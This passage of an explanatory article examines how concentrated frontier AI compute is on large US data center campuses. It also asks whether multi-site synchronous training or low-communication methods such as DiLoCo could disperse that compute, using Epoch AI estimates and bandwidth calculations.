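# Will frontier AI compute stay on a few large campuses? The forces that could disperse it

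## How concentrated is frontier AI compute today, and what holds it together?

Frontier AI compute is the computing capacity companies use to develop and run the most advanced artificial intelligence models. It consists of specialized chips, mainly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and in-house designs such as Google's TPUs, installed by the hundred thousand in purpose-built data centers. Much of it is at a few very large sites, most of them in the United States. Several things could spread it out: methods for training one model at several sites, the growing amount of computing used to run models, new sources of power, construction abroad, and more efficient chips and algorithms.

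A campus is one or more data center buildings that stand close together and share an owner or operator. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of such sites from satellite images and permits, uses a rule of thumb of less than 10 km apart. A campus's size can be given as IT power or in H100-equivalents (H100e). IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment; cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50%. One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022, and is a common unit for adding up different kinds of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is about 2 quadrillion per second, so one Google TPUv7 counts as roughly 2.3 H100e. The conversion leaves out memory and networking, so two campuses with equal H100e may train a model at different speeds.

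Training creates a model. Chips process a very large body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Pretraining, the first stage, requires the closest coordination among chips. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. A frontier run trains a model at or near the largest scale any developer has reached at the time.

The location of frontier AI compute matters for security and oversight. A gigawatt site is hard to vet because thousands of workers from many firms build it, and hard to hide because its cooling equipment shows up on satellite images, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. If developers spread the work over many sites, governments may find it much harder to track who can train a frontier model, a worry that the AI policy publication Transformer discusses in *Decentralized training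 isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

### Measures of concentration

Dispersal here means a fall in the share of frontier compute that the largest campuses hold. Compute can disperse across sites, owners or countries, and one kind of dispersal can happen without the others. If Microsoft moved half the chips on one of its campuses to a new campus in a neighboring US state, compute would disperse across sites but not across owners or countries. If Oracle sold half of its Texas campus to a rival, compute would disperse across owners, but the chips would stay in place. A new campus in the United Arab Emirates under a local owner would disperse compute in all three ways.

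The share of all AI compute at the largest sites is also distinct from the number of sites that one frontier run needs. If companies build a hundred mid-sized data centers to answer users' questions, the share at the largest sites falls, but a frontier run may still need one giant campus, and only the few companies with access to such a campus can attempt it. If a developer links three giant campuses and trains one model on all of them, the run uses three sites instead of one, but the share of compute at the largest sites stays the same. That share may even rise if the link works and the developer decides to enlarge all three campuses as a result.

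The share held by the top few sites is an easy figure to compute, but it hides how unequal those sites are among themselves. The effective number of sites takes that into account. If $s_i$ is the share of site $i$, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

If one site has 60% of the compute and four others have 10% each, the squared shares add up to 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40, and the effective number of sites is 1 / 0.40 = 2.5. Compute is then as concentrated as it would be across two and a half sites of equal size. If each of the five sites had 20%, the effective number would be 5.

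### The largest campuses in November 2026

In late November 2026 Epoch AI tracked 99 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts (GW). Cooling and other overhead bring the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice the peak demand of New York City. On average, though, the sites draw only 60 to 80% of their maximum power. The five largest account for about 4.4 GW of the IT power, or 28%. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for these five and the users it lists for each.

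| Campus | Owner | Users | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (Tennessee) | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Indiana) | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Texas) | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Ohio) | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Georgia) | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

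The campuses rank differently by power than by computing capacity, so a claim that one is "the largest" should say which measure it uses. New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less compute, with about 790 H100e per megawatt compared with Abilene's 1,240. Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, while the other four campuses run mostly on Nvidia's.

The ranking of the largest campuses also depends on the date. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated November 6, still ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. Weeks later Colossus 2 had added 300 MW. By Epoch AI's count, the record for compute at one site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024 and has changed hands repeatedly. The estimates are also imprecise. An IT power figure falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about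 80% of the time, and the gap between the first and second campus is smaller than that margin.

The figures for the top five sites are enough to put upper and lower bounds on the effective number of sites in the whole list. If the other 94 sites were all the same size, the 99 would be as concentrated as 45 equal sites. If the remaining power were instead in sites as large as Fairwater Atlanta, the effective number would be about 22. Either way, the tracked capacity is spread across far more than two or three sites.

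These figures don't give the five campuses' share of the world's compute, because Epoch AI chose the 99 sites largely for their size. With some exceptions, it looks for sites that opened in 2024 or later and will reach roughly 100 MW or more, and it acknowledges that it misses many smaller ones. As of December 3, 2026, it estimated that it covered 46% of the AI computing capacity operating worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. If the five campuses' share of tracked compute equals their share of tracked power, they have roughly 13% of the world total, or anywhere from 8% to 22% given the uncertainty about coverage alone.

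That share is close to an older estimate. In November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e that chipmakers had delivered. The five largest sites today hold 4.85 million, almost twice as much. The world's stock has also grown, so the largest sites' share may have risen slightly or stayed the same. The two estimates use different denominators and are too coarse to show which, but they give no sign of a large fall.

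Compute is more concentrated by country, at least among the largest campuses. All five campuses are in the United States, and 37 of the 99 tracked sites are in five states: Texas with 15, Ohio and Virginia with 7 each, and Nebraska and Iowa with 4 each. Site counts don't show each country's share, though, because Epoch AI started with American sites and, to balance its coverage, now includes smaller sites abroad than it would in the United States.

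### Owners and users

Ownership has become more concentrated even as companies opened more sites. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American "hyperscalers", the companies that run data centers on the largest scale, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google owned the most because of its own TPUs. The figures cover all AI chips, including those that rank ads or serve cloud customers, so they describe the overall market better than the frontier.

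OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent nearly all the hardware they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company. A ranking by users therefore looks different. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025: OpenAI 1.74 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. The total of 6.1 million is about 38% of the 16 million H100e that Epoch AI believes were running worldwide at the time, so most AI compute was not frontier compute.

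Developers had already spread this compute across multiple sites. At the end of 2025, the largest tracked campus that OpenAI used was Fairwater Atlanta, which it shared with Microsoft. The campus had about 370,000 H100e, equal to at most a fifth of OpenAI's total. Anthropic depended more on a single campus, New Carlisle, where about 470,000 H100e made up roughly 40% of Anthropic's estimated compute.

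A frontier training run uses only part of a developer's compute. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. xAI, now part of SpaceX, trained its 2025 model Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100e. Runs have grown since, but Colossus 2 alone now has nearly 15 times that capacity, and SpaceX rents part of it to others. So a developer can spread its compute across a dozen sites and still do each large run at one of them. The reasons for doing so are only partly technical.

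### Why the chips that train one model sit close together

In each training step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the model's errors, and then change it. The gradient is the list of proposed changes, with one number for every parameter. A frontier model is too large for any single chip, and one chip would take millennia to process its training data, so engineers divide the work in several ways at once. These ways differ greatly in how much data the chips have to exchange.

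Data parallelism gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model and a different portion of the batch. The groups compute their gradients separately, then average them once per step so that all the copies stay identical. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the volume of gradient data as the number of parameters times the bytes per value. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, the gradient is 2 terabytes.

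Tensor parallelism divides the work much more finely. A model consists of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input, and tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside every layer. Each chip then has only part of a layer's result, and the chips must combine the parts before the calculation can continue. They exchange activations, the intermediate results, whose size Avesani and colleagues give as $B \times T \times d \times s$: the number of text sequences being processed, the tokens (word fragments) in each, the width of the model's internal representation, and the bytes per value. For one sequence of 8,192 tokens in a model of width 16,384, at two bytes per value, that is 268 megabytes. This is far less than 2 terabytes, but the exchange recurs in every layer, at least once on the way forward through the model and again on the way back, when the chips compute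 the gradient. A model with 100 layers needs at least 200 exchanges per sequence, about 54 gigabytes in all, and the next calculation has to wait for each of them.

Pipeline parallelism assigns whole blocks of layers to different groups of chips, which pass activations from one group to the next. Each transfer is as large as a tensor-parallel exchange, but transfers happen only between blocks. With four blocks, there are three transfers in the forward pass and three in the backward pass, instead of 200. However, later groups sit idle until their input arrives, and distance adds to the wait. *GeoPipe* (2025), a design for training across data centers, sends pipeline traffic between sites because it is infrequent and predictable, and keeps tensor traffic within each site.

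Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, has 2 trillion parameters but uses 288 billion for each token. Engineers place the experts on different chips, so tokens have to travel to their experts and back at every expert layer. This traffic grows with the number of experts per token. *HybridEP* (2025) argues that splitting a model this way works poorly over links between data centers, and proposes a modified method that can run across them.

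How often the chips must exchange data matters so much because each exchange adds delay. A signal in optical fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, and *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) puts the round trip between the American coasts at 43 milliseconds. Two hundred tensor-parallel exchanges in a row over that distance would take more than 8 seconds for one sequence. The hypothetical 10 GW run in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* allows about 5 seconds for a whole training step. Inside a rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, a hop takes less than a microsecond, so delay adds well under a millisecond to the same 200 exchanges. A run that used only data parallelism between the coasts would exchange data over that distance once per step.

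Bandwidth also falls with distance. An Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs, each of which can send about 7,200 gigabits per second to the others. Between racks in the same building, each GPU has 400 gigabits per second, or 800 with the newest network interfaces, which is 9 to 18 times less than within the rack. Between buildings on a campus, the delay is still tiny (50 microseconds for 10 km), but bandwidth starts to depend on how much fiber the owner has laid and how many chips share it. Over long distances, that shared capacity becomes the main limit. Epoch AI's hypothetical network would join 23 sites by links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Divided among an average of 160,000 GPUs per site, that is about 37 gigabits per second for each GPU, a tenth or less of what it has between racks.

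Engineers fit the exchanges to this ladder. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) observes that a single group exchange will probably stay either within a rack or among matching chips in different racks, and that such a group often has fewer than 100 members. The need for closeness is therefore strongest at small scale. This explains why companies pack more than 100 kilowatts of equipment into one rack, ten times the usual figure in data centers that do other work, but not why they would want a gigawatt in one place. Only the averaging of gradients has to span an entire run, and Google has already done that across several nearby data centers, when it trained Gemini 2.5 using data parallelism.

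Frontier developers train synchronously, which binds the whole run together. All chips must exchange results at every step before any of them can continue, so if one chip is 10% slower than the rest, the run is 10% slower. Patel and colleagues describe a ByteDance run in which a growing number of slightly slow chips cut the share of computing capacity in productive use from 40% to 30%, until engineers found and removed them. Failures do more damage than slow chips. They used to force the entire job to stop and restart from a saved copy, and they happen more often in runs with more chips and links.

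The 2024 account is now dated on this point. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes a network protocol that spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and routes around failures within microseconds. The design can connect about 131,000 GPUs with two tiers of switches, where a conventional network would need three or four. OpenAI uses it on its largest GB200 machines, including those at Abilene and in Microsoft's Fairwater sites. It has seen several links drop out every minute during training without a measurable effect on the run. OpenAI reported these results itself, but they come from production runs. So far the protocol mostly strengthens the case for large sites, because it increases the number of chips that one site can keep synchronized.

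### Reasons to build on one site

If the network does not by itself require a giant campus, the practicalities of construction explain much of why companies still build one. A company that builds 5 GW in one place needs approval from one set of local authorities, while five 1 GW sites need five approvals under different rules, plus permits for the fiber that crosses state lines between them. About 3,000 people were also working on the Abilene campus in July 2025, and a developer that stays on one site can move a crew of that size from one building to the next instead of recruiting skilled workers again elsewhere.

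A single campus needs only one utility contract and one grid connection, which is simpler to manage than five of each. But utilities hesitate to sign very large power contracts, because they would have to invest in power lines for a customer who might go bankrupt or need less power than it expected. Epoch AI thinks utilities may prefer several smaller loads in different regions. The advantage of a single contract therefore shrinks as the campus grows, and at some size the contract becomes the main obstacle.

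Splitting a training run across sites also makes it harder to operate. Each link between sites can fail mid-run, and engineers have to adapt the software that schedules the work, saves copies of the model and keeps the sites in step. Partly for these reasons, Epoch AI expects companies to take as much power as they can get in one place and use several sites only when they must. Epoch AI infers this from the engineering rather than from developers' statements, but it is consistent with what developers are building. For example, the data center developer Crusoe has designed a campus in Wyoming that starts at 1.8 GW and could grow to 10 GW.

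The last reason to build on a single campus is that future training methods may require it. Any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but a method that requires heavy communication may work only on one campus. A site like Colossus 2 costs nearly $50 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and the company that pays for it cannot know how it will be training models in three years. Recent changes have mostly reduced the need for communication. More computing now goes into generating synthetic data and into reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its results, and both are easy to divide among sites. A single campus would protect a developer if new methods needed more communication again, but it is hard to tell how much developers would pay for that protection.

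Permits, construction crews and power contracts constrain a company mainly when it builds. Google, Microsoft and Amazon each already own several large campuses, so whether they use one campus or several depends more on how much time and money it takes to connect them.

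## Can several distant campuses train one model in step?

A company can train one frontier model across several campuses by extending data parallelism to all of them. If the campuses average their gradients over dedicated fiber after every step, training remains synchronous and in principle gives the same result as training on a single campus. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains across buildings. It covers only synchronous methods that in principle preserve the single-campus result, so that the network doesn't complicate the work of the teams who tune and debug the model.

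Training in step makes chips wait while the campuses exchange data. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) recommends staying as close to synchronous training as possible, but considers synchronous training infeasible over long, low-capacity links because the chips would sit idle too much of the time. Dedicated fiber can have far more capacity. The capacity a run needs depends on how long the chips compute in each step and how long the exchange takes.

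### Batch size and the length of a step

Developers measure the size of a batch in tokens. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, so the model needs fewer steps and the campuses exchange data less often. Past a certain point, though, the extra tokens add little new information. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, locate that point with the relation

$$D = D_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right).$$

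Here $B$ is the batch size, $B_{\text{crit}}$ is the critical batch size, $D$ is the number of training tokens the model needs to reach a given loss (prediction error), and $D_{\min}$ is the number it would need with very small batches. A run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum data. Tripling the batch from there raises the requirement to four times the minimum but cuts the number of steps by only a third.

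Bergsma and colleagues find that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens and does not depend on model size. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) describes this square-root law as the standard finding, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the critical batch size depends on the amount of data and hardly on model size. A run with a hundred times more data can therefore use batches about ten times as large.

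### Epoch AI's 10 GW example

Epoch AI's hypothetical 10 GW training run shows what these relations imply for a very large model. It uses 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of fiber connects them. The 10 GW, which includes cooling, would support about 51,000 GB200 racks with 3.7 million GPUs. The model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. That takes about 5 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations (FLOP), or 100 times as many as training Grok 4 took. Epoch AI assumes the whole run is pretraining because that is the hardest case for distant sites.

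Extrapolating from Bergsma and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that the critical batch size for 2,000 trillion tokens of data is 1.1 billion tokens. At that batch size, the run has 2,000 trillion / 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million steps. For the run to finish in 100 days, each step can take at most about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI wants the exchange between sites to take less than 5% of that, or roughly a quarter of a second.

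The sites would average their gradients with an algorithm called ring all-reduce. Each site cuts its gradient into 23 pieces and passes them to its neighbors in both directions. Every site adds its own numbers to the pieces that arrive, and the finished sums travel on until all sites have them. The whole exchange takes one trip around the ring, and each link carries about one full gradient in each direction. The synchronization time is therefore

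$$t_{\text{sync}} = \frac{L}{v} + \frac{N\,b}{W},$$

where $L$ is the length of the ring, $v$ is the speed of the signal in fiber (about 200,000 km per second), $N$ is the number of parameters, $b$ is the number of bits per value and $W$ is the bandwidth of each link. With 16 bits per value and links of 6 petabits per second, this gives

$$\frac{4{,}800}{200{,}000}\ \text{s} + \frac{72\times10^{12}\times 16}{6\times10^{15}}\ \text{s} = 24\ \text{ms} + 192\ \text{ms} = 216\ \text{ms}.$$

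The exchanges would add 4.5% to each step, or four or five days to the 100-day run. Switches at the 23 sites add less than a millisecond in total. Doubling the length of the ring would add only another 24 ms, so distance matters little.

In practice, chips can do much of the exchange while they compute, though the estimate assumes they sit idle during it. They calculate the gradient layer by layer, from last to first, and can send each layer's part while they work on the next. Meta already does this between buildings, and according to Li and colleagues, only the first layer's exchange has no overlap with computation. Chips can also do other work while they wait. *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training* (Palak, Reddy and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) reports GPU utilization of up to 94% when part of the work of inference fills the gaps.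 This doesn't shorten the training run, but it wastes less of the chips' time.

### Smaller batches and slower links

The batch size is the least certain number in the example. Bergsma and colleagues worked with small models and a dataset of 627 billion tokens, so Epoch AI has to extrapolate their law to a dataset more than 3,000 times larger. An independent fit by Zhang and colleagues, $B_{\text{crit}} = 22.91\,D^{0.47}$, gives only about 360 million tokens for that dataset. Part of the gap comes from definitions. Zhang and colleagues call a batch critical when it requires 20% more data than the minimum, while Bergsma and colleagues set the threshold at 100%, so the two fits are closer than their results suggest.

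Actual batches are much smaller. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained V3 with at most 63 million tokens per batch, and Li and colleagues put the critical batch size for recent models in the tens of millions. But those models were trained on far less data. Under the square-root law, going from 30 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 4 Behemoth, to 2,000 trillion would multiply the critical size by about eight. That suggests a critical size of several hundred million tokens, so 1.1 billion is probably toward the high end.

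The links also have far more capacity than an ordinary connection between two data centers. WhiteFiber (2026), a data center company, reported a test link of 111 terabits per second over 83 km of existing fiber. Epoch AI's links bundle about 120 pairs of fibers to reach 54 times that capacity. The table applies the synchronization formula to three batch sizes and three link speeds to show how many days the exchanges would add to the 100-day run if the chips always waited for them.

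| Link between neighboring sites | 1.1 billion tokens per batch (4.8 s steps) | 360 million tokens (1.6 s) | 63 million tokens (0.27 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 petabits per second | 4.5 days | 14 days | 79 days |
| 1 petabit per second | 25 days | 76 days | 432 days |
| 111 terabits per second | 219 days | 669 days | about 3,800 days |

The table keeps the number of tokens fixed, although smaller batches can reach the same loss with somewhat fewer tokens. If the critical batch size is 1.1 billion tokens, a run with 360 million tokens per batch would need about 1,330 trillion tokens instead of 2,000 trillion. On the fast links it would finish in about 76 days, including exchanges. But this assumes that the chips stay equally efficient, and with 3.7 million GPUs there would be only about 100 tokens per GPU in each step. Large batches are therefore partly a consequence of using so many chips,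 wherever they are.

A slower link is harder to work around. To see what determines the bandwidth a run needs, one can divide the transfer time by the computing time. Training takes about 6 FLOP per token for every parameter the model uses, so the ratio is

$$\frac{N b / W}{6 N_a B / R} = \frac{N}{N_a}\cdot\frac{b\,R}{6\,B\,W},$$

where $N_a$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $R$ is the rate at which the chips do useful work, in FLOP per second. The size of the model cancels out, except for the ratio $N/N_a$. In Epoch AI's example that ratio is 18, because the model has a mixture-of-experts design. A model without experts that required the same computation would have a gradient one-eighteenth the size, and the sites could synchronize in about 35 ms.

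Li and colleagues observed the same problem on 128 GPUs. With 128 experts and a congested link between buildings, training ran 49% faster when they used pipeline parallelism across the link and kept data parallelism inside the buildings. So a developer whose gradients are too large for its fiber may be able to use pipeline parallelism between sites instead, though this method is more sensitive to lost data.

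By this ratio, if the same 10 GW powered chips twice as fast as the 2025 hardware Epoch AI assumes, the links would need twice the bandwidth for the same batch size. Training on more data would offset part of this increase by raising the critical batch size. If a developer quadrupled the computation in a 100-day run and split the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, the data would double, the critical batch size would grow by a factor of 1.4, and the required bandwidth would grow by a factor of 2.8.

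Sending fewer bits per value would shorten transfers between campuses. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated a 1,000 km link and found that it carried three times as many updates with 5 bits per value as with 16. In Epoch AI's example, 5 bits would cut the transfer from 192 ms to 60 ms. But Reddy's 5-bit result comes from a network of just 22,000 parameters, and the simulated sites exchanged updates only every 50 steps. No one yet knows how much precision a frontier model needs late in training, when the remaining improvements are small.

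### Cost and permits

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million. Of that, $290 million is for the fiber, which costs about $6,700 per kilometer to buy and $53,000 per kilometer to bury. The other $120 million is for 240 switches at each site. The whole network would cost less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centers, a figure that excludes another $150 billion for the racks.

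The estimate is probably too low, because it has no entry for transceivers, the devices that convert electrical signals to light and back. At 800 gigabits per second per channel, each link has 7,500 channels, and each channel needs a transceiver at both ends, so the ring would need 345,000 of them. At an assumed $10,000 each, they would cost about $3.5 billion, several times as much as the rest of the network. The total would still be only about 4% of the construction cost, so cost is unlikely to rule the network out.

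Permits for the interstate fiber are harder to price, and a single missing stretch would break the ring. *GeoPipe* dismisses dedicated high-bandwidth networks between data centers as impractical, but it mainly addresses companies that rent chips and use shared links. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) considers such networks more feasible for the largest cloud companies, which could use some of the large amount of unused "dark" fiber already laid across the United States. That would avoid much of the digging, but only where enough fibers run along the right route.

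### Nvidia's two-site test

Nvidia has tested synchronous training over a long distance on real hardware. It first trained the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on 3,072 GPUs in a Chicago data center. It then split the same number of GPUs evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The two-site run kept more than 96% of the single-site throughput. The share of the GPUs' peak computing capacity in productive use fell from 51% to 49%.

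The engineers reduced the long-distance traffic by averaging gradients in three stages. The chips in each data center first combined their gradients, so that each chip held one slice of the local sum. The two data centers then exchanged these slices, and finally each data center distributed the result among its own chips. The software also split the long-distance transfers into chunks and sent them while the chips were computing.

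A simulation by the fiber maker Corning produced a very different result for the same distance. In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) simulated training a 175-billion-parameter model on 8,192 GPUs in two data centers. Training took about 26 times as long at 1,000 km as at 0.3 km with H100s, and about four times as long with the older, slower A100s. They conclude that the best distance is 10 to 100 km.

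In Corning's simulation, the data centers exchange the gradient layer by layer in many small messages, so the travel time delays each step many times. Epoch AI's formula counts it only once per step. Doubling the simulated bandwidth made almost no difference. Nvidia's measured result is better evidence of what is possible at 1,000 km, but Corning's simulation suggests that developers can't simply use the same exchange pattern between distant sites that they use inside a building.

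Nvidia measured a round trip of 21 ms, about twice what 1,000 km of fiber would take. The cable probably took a much longer route than a straight line between the cities. If the same were true of Epoch AI's ring, the synchronization time would rise only from 216 to 240 ms.

### From 3,000 chips to hundreds of thousands

Nvidia's test shows that a 21 ms delay need not slow synchronous training much. It reveals less about bandwidth, because Nvidia gives neither the link's capacity nor the batch size. A run on 300,000 chips of the same speed would compute about 100 times as fast as Nvidia's. If its model had 18 times as many parameters as it used for each token, the link would need about 1,800 times the bandwidth to keep the same overhead at the same batch size.

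If 300,000 GB200 GPUs trained such a model at 30% of their peak rate, with DeepSeek's batch of 63 million tokens, the link would need almost 7 petabits per second to keep the transfer to 5% of the computing time. That is slightly more than in Epoch AI's far larger run. If the chips could overlap the transfer with half of their computing time, 0.7 petabits per second would be enough. Larger batches would reduce the required bandwidth proportionally. A developer could therefore face Epoch AI's bandwidth problem long before it has 10 GW.

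Heavy traffic also causes losses that the formula leaves out. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) simulated gradients arriving from a site 5 ms away just as the local chips were exchanging data among the model's experts. The switch ran out of memory and dropped about 91% of the incoming packets, so the sender had to retransmit most of the data and the transfer took 1.64 times as long. Adding memory at the receiving site shortened whole training steps by up to about 5%, which is as much as Epoch AI's entire allowance for synchronization.

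Li and colleagues find a similar effect in simulations based on a Meta run with 100,000 GPUs. When they raised the delay between buildings from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond, the delay over 200 km of fiber, each step took 7% longer on a perfect network. With 0.02% of packets lost, it took 30% longer. In Meta's data centers, packet loss between regions is more than 20 times as high as inside a building.

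Failures are an even larger problem. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta can expect a failure every 18 minutes with that many GPUs. Restarting the whole job takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run like Nvidia's would have one about every 10 hours. Epoch AI's 3.7 million GPUs would have one about every 30 seconds, so a job that had to restart each time would never make progress.

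A single campus with as many chips would have nearly the same problem with failures. In a 32,000-GPU run at Meta, switches and cables caused only 5% of the interruptions, while GPU memory alone caused 23%. OpenAI's method of routing around broken links therefore solves only a small part of the problem, and the links between sites would add relatively few failures, although each failure could affect many more chips.

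Splitting the run into separate copies of the model can even help training continue when a chip breaks. Meta's method removes only the copy with the broken chip and lets the others continue, which raises the share of time spent on training from 44% to 80%. Each copy stays within one data center, and the copies exchange gradients between data centers, much as distant campuses would. Salpekar and colleagues measured the recovery time on 98,000 GPUs but checked the effect on the model's quality on only 256.

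Other companies have done larger synchronous runs than Nvidia's, but over shorter distances. Since Llama 4, Meta has trained on more than 100,000 GPUs spread across several buildings, with about 11% of the traffic passing between them. Those buildings are at the near end of a range that starts at around 10 km. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, but neither has disclosed the distances. The published evidence covers 100,000 chips at short range and 3,000 at long range, and a frontier run on distant campuses would need the larger number of chips at the longer range. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on more than 10,000 chips in nine clusters that lost less than 6% of its time to the exchange, but it did so by giving up synchronous training.

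## Can training work when the sites exchange little data?

In November 2026 the company Core Automation trained one model on two clusters with a link of 25 gigabits per second (Gbps) between them. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10 GW run assumes links with 240,000 times that capacity. Over a 25 Gbps link, one 16-bit exchange of its 72-trillion-parameter model would take

$$\frac{72\times10^{12}\times16}{25\times10^{9}}\ \text{s} = 46{,}080\ \text{s},$$

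or nearly 13 hours. The run has 1.8 million steps, so an exchange after every step would stretch it to more than 2,600 years.

Low-communication training avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites exchange updates only occasionally. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the resulting model differs from one trained on a single campus. A developer who uses such a method spends less on fiber but risks a worse model.

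### DiLoCo

Many of these methods build on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe it as two nested loops. In the inner loop, each of $M$ sites starts from the same parameters and takes $H$ ordinary training steps on its own share of the data. It uses an inner optimizer, typically AdamW, to turn gradients into parameter changes. The difference between where site $m$ started and where it ended is its outer gradient:

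$$\Delta_m = \theta^{(t-H)} - \theta_m^{(t)}.$$

In the outer loop, the sites average their outer gradients into $\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \Delta_m$. An outer optimizer then treats this average as if it were the gradient of a single large step. In simplified form,

$$v \leftarrow \mu v + \Delta, \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-H)} - \eta v.$$

The momentum $v$ is a sum of past outer gradients in which older ones count less, $\mu$ sets how slowly their weight decays, and $\eta$ is the outer learning rate. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum, a variant that adds a look-ahead step. After the update, all sites continue from the new parameters $\theta^{(t)}$.

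Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and after $H$ steps it is 0.90 at one site and 0.80 at the other. The outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15. Without momentum and with $\eta = 1$, the new value is 0.85, the plain average of the two sites' values. With $\mu = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.8$ and a momentum of 0.10 from earlier rounds, $v$ becomes 0.24 and the new value is about 0.81, close to the value at the site that moved further. The DiLoCo paper reports that momentum gives a much better model than plain averaging.

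DiLoCo reduces total traffic by a factor of $H$, often in the hundreds. This reduction is not enough for Epoch AI's example. With $H = 100$, the sites would exchange data 18,000 times, which would still take 26 years at 25 Gbps.

A larger $H$ lets the copies drift further apart. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a simplified case where both optimizers are plain gradient descent, the expected squared distance between two sites' models is at most $2\alpha^2\sigma^2H$. Here $\alpha$ is the inner learning rate and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradients. Doubling $H$ halves the traffic but doubles the limit on drift. Developers can't use the formula to work out how large $H$ can be, because distance is a poor guide to quality. In the paper's experiments, the methods with the smallest distances between sites did not always train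 best.

### Spreading the exchange over time

The original DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic. At the end of each round, every site sends a whole model at once, and the chips wait until the exchange is over. The slowest link determines how long that takes, and Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues point out that one failed link can abort the whole exchange.

Streaming DiLoCo, a version from 2025, divides the model into $P$ fragments and exchanges them at different times. The sites synchronize fragment $p$ at each training step $t$ where $t \bmod H = t_p$, with $t_p$ being that fragment's place in the schedule. They still exchange each fragment only once every $H$ steps. With 24 fragments and $H = 24$, the setting in Google's latest experiments, the sites exchange one fragment per step.

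The chips also keep training while a fragment is in transit, and apply the result a few steps late. A short delay has little effect on the model. Finally, the sites can compress each value from 16 bits to 4. If transfers never stop, the link needs an average bandwidth of

$$W = \frac{N\,b}{H\,t_{\text{step}}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $b$ the bits per value and $t_{\text{step}}$ the length of a step. For Epoch AI's model, with 4 bits, $H = 24$ and steps of 4.8 seconds, this comes to 2.5 terabits per second in each direction.

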